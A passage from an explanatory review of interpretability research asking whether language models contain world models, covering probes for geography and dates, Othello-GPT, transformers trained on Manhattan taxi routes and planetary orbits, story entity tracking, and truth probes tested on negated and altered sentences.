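### How a predictor with no map scores 0.96

A high R² requires little geographical detail. For example, given six cities, two in each of three countries, one could predict each city's latitude as the mean latitude of the two cities in its country.

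| City | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 69.6° | 64.75° |
| Oslo | 59.9° | 64.75° |
| Paris | 48.9° | 46.1° |
| Marseille | 43.3° | 46.1° |
| Cairo | 30.0° | 27.05° |
| Aswan | 24.1° | 27.05° |

The squared errors add up to about 80, and the squared distances from the overall mean of 46° add up to about 1,500, so R² is 1 − 80/1,500, or about 0.95. This predictor puts Oslo more than 500 kilometres too far north and can't be used to tell which of two cities in the same country is further north. It scores well because most of the variation in latitude is between countries.

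The same holds for the real data. Barenholtz tested a predictor that received only each place's true country and answered with the mean coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's. For the historical figures, a predictor that received only the century of death scored 1.00 to two decimal places, because the data span nearly 2,800 years. When he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, which discards all detail within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

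These predictors are given the correct country or century, which a language model has to infer, so the comparison is not like for like. But they show that a model could score 0.88 even if it identified the country only fairly well. Barenholtz found that Llama-2 outperformed word vectors mostly at this coarse sorting by country or century. Within countries, its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on the items with a GloVe vector. Within centuries, the correlation was 0.12. Word vectors had even lower correlations.

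One of his further tests suggests that Llama-2 contains more local detail than this. He removed from the activations everything that a linear function of a place's country could predict, and almost none of the R² remained. But a new probe fitted to what was left still ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The ordinary probe understates this local order because ridge regression minimises the total error, which depends mainly on differences between countries. When he also removed everything that GloVe could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore have a good deal of order within countries that a linear function of these word vectors cannot predict.

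Barenholtz also left out whole continents, which is a harder test than leaving out single countries because a missing country usually has neighbours in the training set. Every representation did worse than guessing the mean of the held-out coordinates. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median longitude error was 153 degrees, slightly worse than GloVe's 142. When he left out blocks of time instead, the language models had a small advantage. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors stayed below zero. The language models' dates for the earliest and latest blocks were still wrong by centuries.

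### Why word statistics contain maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why maps and timelines should appear at all. For two words i and j, let q be the number of times they occur near each other, divided by the number expected if words were drawn independently. Word-embedding methods approximately break down a large table with the entries

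Mᵢⱼ = 2(q − 1)/(q + 1)

into its strongest components, and each word's values on those components make up its vector. Karkada and colleagues assume that for certain families of words, such as years or places, q depends only on how far apart the two things are in time or space. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both years by a decade would leave q unchanged.

Four towns on a railway line, each one stop from the next, are enough to see what follows. Suppose neighbouring towns occur together 1.67 times as often as chance would predict, towns two stops apart 1.29 times, and towns three stops apart 1.13 times. The entries of M are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If each town's entry with itself is 1, the strongest component after centring gives the towns the values

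2, 1, −1, −2

which is their order along the line. The spacing is wrong, since the middle gap is twice as wide as the others. Another component has the values 1, −2, 2, −1. A linear probe that adds seven tenths of the first to one tenth of the second gets 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, and these are evenly spaced. The text never has to mention the order of the stations. It is enough that people write about nearby towns together more often than about distant ones.

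When there are many words, the components become waves. The strongest rises or falls slowly across the whole range, and the weaker ones go up and down more often. A probe recovers a date by adding waves together to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for r components and a space of D dimensions, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D) when r is large. Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

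The theory is about word embeddings, but some of its predictions also hold for language models. Karkada and colleagues built a table M using only the distances between the centres of the 48 contiguous American states. Its main components looked much like those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and also like those of activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They compared the components by eye and chose two parameters by inspection.

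Word vectors arrange the months in a circle. In a second experiment, Karkada and colleagues erased all the information about which months occur together, and the circle remained. They attribute this to the seasons, which affect how a large part of the vocabulary is used. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August", so these other words still determine each month's position.

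If the theory is right, a probe could fail on continents left out of its fitting even if the activations arranged all the continents consistently. Fitting a probe without the Americas selects a mixture of waves that forms a straight line across the other continents, but doesn't determine what that mixture does over the Americas. The failure still counts against the stronger claim that the model contains a ready-made latitude and longitude that a probe only has to read off.

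### Whether the statistics explain the map away

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their result as evidence that language models learn representations that reflect the real world, rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Barenholtz's experiment undermines this argument because fixed word vectors, a clear example of such statistics, pass a large part of the same test. He concludes that decoding accuracy and success on held-out items can't show that language models have world models, not that the models lack them.

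The choice between tracking the world and tracking text is itself questionable. The names of neighbouring towns appear together more often than those of distant ones because neighbouring towns share roads, rivers, markets and weather, and people write about these things. Lyon's GloVe vector therefore tracks where Lyon is, since different words would surround the name if the city were in Poland. Explaining how location gets from the world into the text and then into the vector doesn't show that the vector fails to track location.

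Because the statistics can account for the map, the map doesn't prove that the model has gone beyond patterns in text, but it is still evidence that the model's states depend on geography.

More useful evidence comes from places or dates that are closer together in writing than in reality. Karkada and colleagues found that the curve word vectors form for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about the wars. The British spellings that Barenholtz found are a clue to longitude only because of where Britain's former colonies are, so a probe that relied heavily on them would put Jamaica too far east. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 paper by Louwerse and Nick Benesh which reports that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of the fictional Middle-earth.

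In all three cases, the word statistics reproduce distortions in the writing. They don't show whether a large language model corrects those distortions. Barenholtz proposes testing models on places and people whose location or date differs from what their names and usual associations suggest.

### What Llama-2 adds

Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 kilometres, less than a third of the entity vectors' 2,448, even though the model must identify each place from its name. Most of the improvement comes from processing inside the network. Before the first layer, the vector for a name's last token predicts coordinates about as well as GloVe does, and averaging over all the name's tokens helps only a little. By layer 24 of 32, R² rises from around 0.5 to 0.88. Llama-2 still scores 0.86 and 0.87 when Barenholtz reduces its activations to 300 numbers, the length of the word vectors, so the improvement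 is not due to the length of the activation vector.

The network therefore does something with a place name that a table of fixed word vectors can't. It might retrieve richer associations for the right place, or compute something closer to a position. This comparison doesn't show which, partly because the systems also differ in training data. Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, which Gurnee and Tegmark suspect explains the gap between them. The local order that remains after removing country and word-vector information is the best evidence of a finer map, but it could also come from associations that GloVe is too crude to capture, such as the names of nearby villages.

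Barenholtz tested no models above 7 billion parameters, so the result may differ for larger ones. Evidence on commercial systems is thin. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used embedding models, which convert text into vectors, from companies including OpenAI and Google. They subtracted the vectors of the earliest texts in a set from those of the latest and ranked the other texts along the resulting direction. This put American presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in roughly the right order without a trained probe. But speeches contain many words that hint at their date, so this result needs the same comparison with static vectors.

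### From decoding to use

These scores don't show whether later layers use the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's.

They held one such neuron in Llama-2-7B at a series of values while the model completed a sentence of the form "[title] by [author] was written in 19". This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. They also set single neurons to zero and recorded where the model's predictions of Wikipedia text worsened most. For one "space neuron", the ten worst-affected passages were all about climate, many of them at the point where the article gives a tropical climate's classification code. For another, the word to be predicted was often "Europe". The neurons clearly affect the output, but the first space neuron seems to matter for something like tropical weather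 and the second for a region. This fits a blend of geography and its usual associations at least as well as it fits latitude.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the activations for city names in GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, as it completed "[city] is located in the country of". Moving a city's activation so that a probe read the true coordinates more accurately raised the model's accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving it the other way cut accuracy to nearly zero. They explain the small gain by saying that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help. That may be right, but pushing an activation far outside its normal range could also damage it in ways unrelated to geography.

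A more specific test showed a weaker effect. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. They then moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and fed the result to the classifier. Its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

Williams applies his two worries about text-only models to this study. Chen and colleagues scored GPT-Neo against the true country rather than how probable an answer is in text, and they tested the match with real geography but with no other structure. Barenholtz's results suggest the arrangement of places implied by word statistics as an obvious alternative. An experimenter could move a city's activation towards its position in that arrangement and compare the effect with moving it towards its true position.

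Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, avoided part of this difficulty by fitting their regression to the model's own answers instead of the true values. In Llama-2-13B they found small sets of directions that predicted the birth year, latitude or population the model would give. They then shifted activations along one direction at a time. Without a shift, the model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. As the shift grew, its answer moved to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across 100 people, the size of the shift and the stated year had a mean rank correlation of 0.84, compared with only 0.55 for longitude.

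This is better evidence that the model uses these directions than a collapse in accuracy, because the answers change gradually and in the expected way. However, the directions are not very specific. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifts had a mean correlation of 0.85 with the property they were meant to change and 0.58 with other properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Some overlap is reasonable, since a later birth usually means a later death, but Heinzerling and Inui suspect that part of each direction represents numerical size in general.

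One of their examples also shows the influence of the text record. The unedited model put the population of the German town of Zittau at 40,000. As they increased the shift along the population direction, the model's answer jumped to 1.3 billion and later to 7.5 billion, figures that writers often give for the populations of China and the world.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for spatial reasoning tasks. Probes recovered the relevant positions with an R² of at most about 0.4, and activation patching in the middle layers reliably shifted the answers. But the positional information was fragile and only weakly influenced the models' decisions.

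Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a model asked who was born first, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper, answers correctly when their activations lie in the right order along the birth-year direction and wrongly when they don't. Answering this would connect the map more closely with the model's performance. A high R² over thousands of names is not enough, because it does not show which errors in the activations lead to errors in the answers.

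## Tests in small worlds whose rules are known

Researchers can more easily connect errors in a model's activations with errors in its answers when they choose the world it is trained on. They can train a transformer on the moves of a board game, the turns of taxi routes or the positions of planets, and compute the true state behind every sequence. They can then compare the model's internal state with the true state at each step, change the internal state, and work out which outputs should follow.

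### What counts as a world model

Li and colleagues proposed a definition of "world model" that experiments can check. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into data, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In a board game, w is a game in progress, α(w) is the list of moves so far, φ(w) is the arrangement of the pieces, and g is usually a linear probe. The equation only has to hold approximately. The function g has to be simple because a complex one could work out the board from the moves without any help from the network.

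Four further terms rule out trivial cases and mark how far a world model reaches:

- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can read φ(w) straight from the data. Real geography is a doubtful case, since word counts already contain a rough map.
- It is emergent if no simple function can read φ(w) from the network's output. A network trained to label the sentiment of reviews has to represent sentiment, so finding it there would be no surprise.
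- It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it.
- It is local if all this holds only for some inputs, such as stories about one kind of scene.

Li and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on accuracy. A program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and they see no point in saying that the program has a model of the game. They also don't require a network to simulate the effects of actions.

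### Reading and editing a game board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out every change of colour from the order of the moves.

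Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such records in *Emergent World Representations*. The model, now known as Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. It was given sequences of moves, written with 60 different tokens, one for each playable square, but no rules or picture of the board. In the version that later studies mostly use, a program picked each move at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn. Othello allows far too many games for a model to memorise.

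The experimenters then tried to read the board from the activations. Small neural networks did this well and linear probes did it much worse, which left open how much of the board the networks were computing themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. In these terms, the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. A linear probe for black would have to detect "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of those two features can do that.

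In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that the accuracy of such a probe rose from 90.8 per cent after the first layer to 99.5 per cent after the sixth. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because a square outside the central four is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The rise across the layers is more informative, because it has to come from discs whose owner has changed.

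To find out whether the model uses the board, the experimenters edited it:

1. They ran the model on the opening moves of a game and recorded the activations.
2. They chose a disc and changed the activation until the probe reported the other colour.
3. They let the later layers continue from the changed activation, repeating the change where those layers might have restored the old value.
4. They compared the moves the model now favoured with the legal moves on the edited board.

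Suppose four squares in a row are empty, white, black and empty, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the leftmost square because this encloses the white disc. If an experimenter edits the model's activations to represent the black disc as white, the move becomes illegal on the edited board unless it encloses a disc in another direction. The list of moves in the input hasn't changed, so a model that used only the list would still predict the move. Othello-GPT's predictions mostly changed to fit the edited board. With the linear directions for "mine" and "yours", an experimenter can make such an edit just by adding a vector to the activation.

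Some edits to Othello-GPT's internal board produce positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that the board representations support predictions even for these positions. This is strong evidence that the board is causal in the sense of Li and colleagues, because the model can't have learned from its training games which moves follow on an impossible board. The board is also emergent, because many different boards allow the same legal moves, so the output alone doesn't determine the board.

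In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models trained to predict Othello moves, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and finding very similar board features across the models.

A model could represent the board correctly without working out moves by the rules of the game. Li and colleagues note that later studies of Othello-GPT found brittle rules of thumb alongside the board representation, and a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong described the whole computation as a "bag of heuristics". Many local rules, each valid for certain squares and stages of the game, could together produce the right board in almost every ordinary game.

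### The streets of Manhattan

Checking whether a model's next move is legal can be a very weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

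Their alternative tests use longer continuations and treat a world as a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences lead to the same state, the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after only one of them, though it may have to be many steps long. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether it correctly identifies the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another.

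Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The rides had real pick-up and drop-off points, and a program filled in the turns on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. Separate models learned from shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes and random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and a probe could apparently read the taxi's location. But the street maps the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced detours.

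In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark with a 12-layer transformer and the shortest routes. They also trained a version to predict eight turns ahead, with extra terms that tied those predictions to the model's later activations.

| Measure | Standard training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
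| Complete routes that are legal and reach the destination | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Current intersection, read by a linear probe | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Compression: continuations accepted after both routes | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Distinction: true differences that the model separates | 21.0% | 20.1% |
| Successful routes when 1% of turns are random detours | 69.2% | 73.3% |

The result in the last row is worse than it looks. At a detour rate of 1 per cent, a ride of 32 turns has a 72 per cent chance (0.99³²) of including no detour. If the test routes were about that long, the standard model failed after nearly every detour. The modified training improved most of the scores slightly.

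In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection, and for 99.6 per cent of intersections these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn then led to the destination in at least one test scene.

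The evidence for streets is slightly weaker. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and then gave the model a legal move, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. They also found a "goal compass", which encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it left the moves legal but made the model much worse at reaching distant destinations. The map of the streets and the goal compass are therefore separate parts of this model, and either can fail without the other.

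They trace the illegal moves to interference. The directions for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the activation space. When the signal for the true position is weak, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may then predict a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. This happened mostly on rides unlike those in training. Training rides began 9 moves from the destination, while the starting points and destinations in the test were a median of 32 moves apart. Of these longer rides, 8.5 per cent included an illegal move. In the harshest detour test, which forced the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, 25.6 per cent of rides did. Removing the interference on the longer rides cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

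Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. A probe identified the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes already travelled, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still located the taxi correctly in 99.8 per cent of cases.

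This is a good answer to the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map. It doesn't necessarily apply to the shortest-route model that Zhong and colleagues tested, whose training data covered far fewer routes through the city and which may well have a poorer map. It also doesn't show that the random-walk model navigates reliably. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world by the sequences a model generates, so the random-walk model fails their standard even if its map is perfect. Li and colleagues define a world model by internal states, so under their definition the random-walk model has one but sometimes fails to use it correctly.

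### What a model carries into a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested sequence models by having them learn something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe is based on the idea that a learner's guesses about unseen cases show which features it relies on.

In the simplest example, an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The tokens are left, right and stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. The experimenters give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 different labellings. A model that generalises by position should give the two sequences the same label every time, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions. The probe scores each property separately,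 with 1 for a perfect model and 0 for an uninformative one.

A transformer pretrained on these sequences always predicted a legal next token, but scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions. For a transformer pretrained on Othello, 99.9 per cent of top predictions were legal, and the scores on the same two measures were 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer without any pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, so learning the game had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board in new tasks.

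Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models instead grouped states by their legal next tokens. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three tokens, while positions 1 and 5 each forbid one. A model that groups positions this way should confuse 2 with 3 more than 1 with 2. All five types of network they tested showed this pattern. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at separating different boards when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to draw the board, and the boards it got wrong often allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones.

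A model can group states in this way and still preserve the differences between them. Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions in the Manhattan model, but a probe could still tell them apart. They argue that this arrangement is useful because a model that confuses two such intersections will at least make a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues' own results contain similar evidence for Othello. Pretraining raised a transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent at telling which colour has more discs, which would be surprising if the model had preserved little information about the board.

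The orbit experiment is the most striking. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving round a sun under Newton's laws, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on unseen solar systems. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

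where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To see what law the model had arrived at, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search found Newton's law every time when it used the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses and positions.

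That comparison favours the simple method, because the transformer had to infer the masses from a list of coordinates. A planet's own mass also barely affects its path round a much heavier sun, so representing it would barely help a model predict paths. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied, and by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The formula then became m₁/exp(r), which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

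The model may have learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's explanation of them. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, which is all the model was trained to do. The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a particular set of underlying variables. The model may still have had a coherent description of orbits, because the probe can only test for a world model that the experimenter has specified.

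Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times, without saying that these 10 values were forces. Most of the predictions for the other times were poor, even though all three models can state Newton's law. Recognising when a law applies is a different ability from knowing it from text, and the test used only five solar systems, too few to show much about whether the models have that ability.

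### Situations described in a prompt

A language model can also represent a world that exists only in its prompt. If Lila puts a bookmark in a bag in a story and then moves it to a drawer, the model needs to represent the bookmark as being in the drawer. Even if an internal state tracks the described situation perfectly, that does not show whether the knowledge stored in the model's parameters follows the actual world.

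Drożdż and Heilbron tested this ability with short stories about people tidying a room. The hardest stories had four objects moving between four containers. In one version, people and models named an object's final location. In the other, people chose between two options, and the experimenters checked whether a model gave a correct continuation a higher probability than an incorrect one.

The people, who had 40 seconds to read each story, were right 75 per cent of the time in the first version and 79 per cent in the second. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were almost always right. Among the open Pythia models, accuracy in the second version rose from 53.5 per cent with 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Kim and Schuster had earlier found no such ability in text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters,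 but their task was more like a logic puzzle, with numbered boxes and long lists of moves.

The models did about equally well when the objects had invented names such as "pothlard", so they weren't guessing from which objects usually go in which containers. The result for the smallest models is less secure. In several of the published examples, the incorrect continuation takes the object from a container the story never mentions, so a model could prefer the correct one just by favouring words already in the text. Drożdż and Heilbron examined only outputs, and say their test can't identify how the models keep track of the objects. They also describe earlier probing work as a warning. In 2021, researchers decoded the states of objects from models' activations, but Kim and Schuster later showed that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases.

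Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to read the spatial relation from its activations. Linear probes were almost perfect. When the experimenters reduced the probes' directions to three dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions. The sum of two directions, such as "above" and "right", was about 6 degrees from the direction for the matching diagonal position, averaged over the four diagonals. In the full activation space the average angle was 67 degrees, so much of this geometry appears only after the reduction.

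They then added one of these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind".

By the criteria of Li and colleagues, this is weak evidence of a learned world model. The word "above" is in the prompt, so a simple function of the input could recover the relation without any model of space. Likewise, if adding a direction makes the model output "left", the experimenters may have found only the direction for that word. A stricter test would use relations that the prompt implies but doesn't state. If the cup is above the table and the table is above the rug, an edit that moves the table below the rug should remove the support for the answer that the cup is above the rug.

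### From small worlds to general language models

Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction alone can produce an internal state that tracks a hidden situation and determines the output. It therefore refutes the general claim that a next-token predictor can contain only associations between tokens. It doesn't show that a large language model has a similar state for every subject. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers can hope to find only local world models in general-purpose systems, so finding one for one subject is weak evidence of one for another.

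The text record of a small world is also unusually accurate and complete. Every Othello game in the synthetic data is legal, and the list of moves fully determines the board. The data has none of the popular mistakes, unstated obvious facts or outdated copies found in ordinary text. An internal state that perfectly tracks the record therefore also perfectly tracks the board, and these experiments can't show what a model does when the record is wrong.

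These tests also can't show what happens when the world changes, because the rules and the streets stayed the same throughout. A detour takes the taxi along an unfamiliar route through the same streets, which is covariate shift. Closing a bridge would be concept shift, since a once-legal turn would become illegal, and a model with a perfect map of the old streets would still send taxis to the bridge. A closer test of temporal drift would be to train a model on dated rides, most of them from before the closure and the rest from after, and check which map it uses when the prompt gives no date.

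Models trained on ordinary text probably also group states by what can come next, much as models in these small worlds group states by their legal next tokens. Training pushes a model harder to represent differences that change what people write next than differences that rarely do. If so, a model could represent the holder of a famous office precisely and the holder of an obscure office vaguely, even if it has read the correct name in both cases. The experiments on games and lattices make this plausible but don't measure it.

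The Manhattan model made illegal turns when a probe could still read the correct intersection from its activations, and strengthening the position signal made those turns less likely. A wrong answer from a language model therefore does not show that its weights lack the right information.

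## Truth judgements on familiar and unfamiliar wording

When a language model answers a question wrongly, its activations may still separate the right answer from the wrong one. Researchers test for this with a truth probe, a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A successful probe is hard to interpret because people tend to write true statements more often than false ones. A probe that detected how often a statement is written would pass many of the same tests as one that detected truth, but it would fail where the written record is misleading.

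### How a truth probe works

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential truth probe in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and recorded the activations at five layers from the middle to the last. They then trained a small neural network on each layer's activations, using statements on five topics, and tested it on a sixth so that it couldn't succeed only by learning facts about one topic, such as animals.

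Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a simpler probe. Its direction is the difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation for true statements and μ⁻ the mean for false ones. A statement with activation x gets the score σ(θ·x), where σ is the logistic function.

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but scores the false ones higher.

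Marks and Tegmark also used activation patching to find where a model stores the information. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt with two statements labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced activations, one at a time, with those from a run in which the last statement was about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement and at its full stop strongly affected whether the model answered "true", so they trained their probes on activations from there.

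### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and one by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no true or false labels. They used LLaMA 30b, according to their post *still no lie detector for llms*. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. For instance, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argue on conceptual grounds that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if models have beliefs.

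Negation causes problems because the labels in a training set usually fit several properties. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as one alternative to truth, since Paris is more closely associated with France than with Japan.

| Statement | True | Closely associated |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

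A probe that had learned association would have an AUC of 1 on the first two rows and 0 on the last two. The probability of the text follows a similar pattern. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability Llama-2-70B assigned to statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but −0.63 when the statements contained "not". For translations of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that measured only how likely a sentence is should therefore reverse its classifications on negated sentences.

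Probes trained on plain statements classify negated ones the wrong way round, but only in the earlier layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on these from layer 4. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then rose until the probes worked well on both kinds in the middle layers. In layer 7, a direction that flips with "not" explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and a direction unaffected by "not" explained about 10 per cent. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that the direction unaffected by "not" dominated.

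Model size seems to have a similar effect. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both forms separated along the same direction.

The later layers of these models thus contain a signal that neither association nor text probability explains, but it doesn't cover every kind of true statement. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country. It scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. A probe could therefore partly recover the truth of the longer statements, but not along the direction learned from the shorter ones.

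### Retraining the probe on altered sentences

A probe can fail on new sentences because the model's activations no longer separate true from false, or because they do so along a direction the probe didn't learn. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguished these cases by altering the wording of a whole dataset and training a new probe on the altered sentences. The new probe can find the new direction if the activations still separate true from false, so if it also does badly, the problem is more likely to be in the activations than in applying an old probe to new sentences.

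They tested ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four main datasets. True-False is Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple statements. MMLU has exam questions on many subjects, OpenBookQA has questions that often need some reasoning, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception. Each item from the last three was a question combined with a right or wrong answer.

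Haller and colleagues measured the separation in three ways. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's on the activation at the last token. The third method, called P(True), uses the model's output. The prompt gives six examples and then asks whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

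The alterations were:

- between one and five typing errors per statement;
- stray punctuation marks, at intervals from every 25 characters down to every 5;
- clauses in the order used by the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have";
- machine translation into French or Spanish;
- negation, which also reverses the right verdict.

To place these on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a statement of N tokens,

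PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

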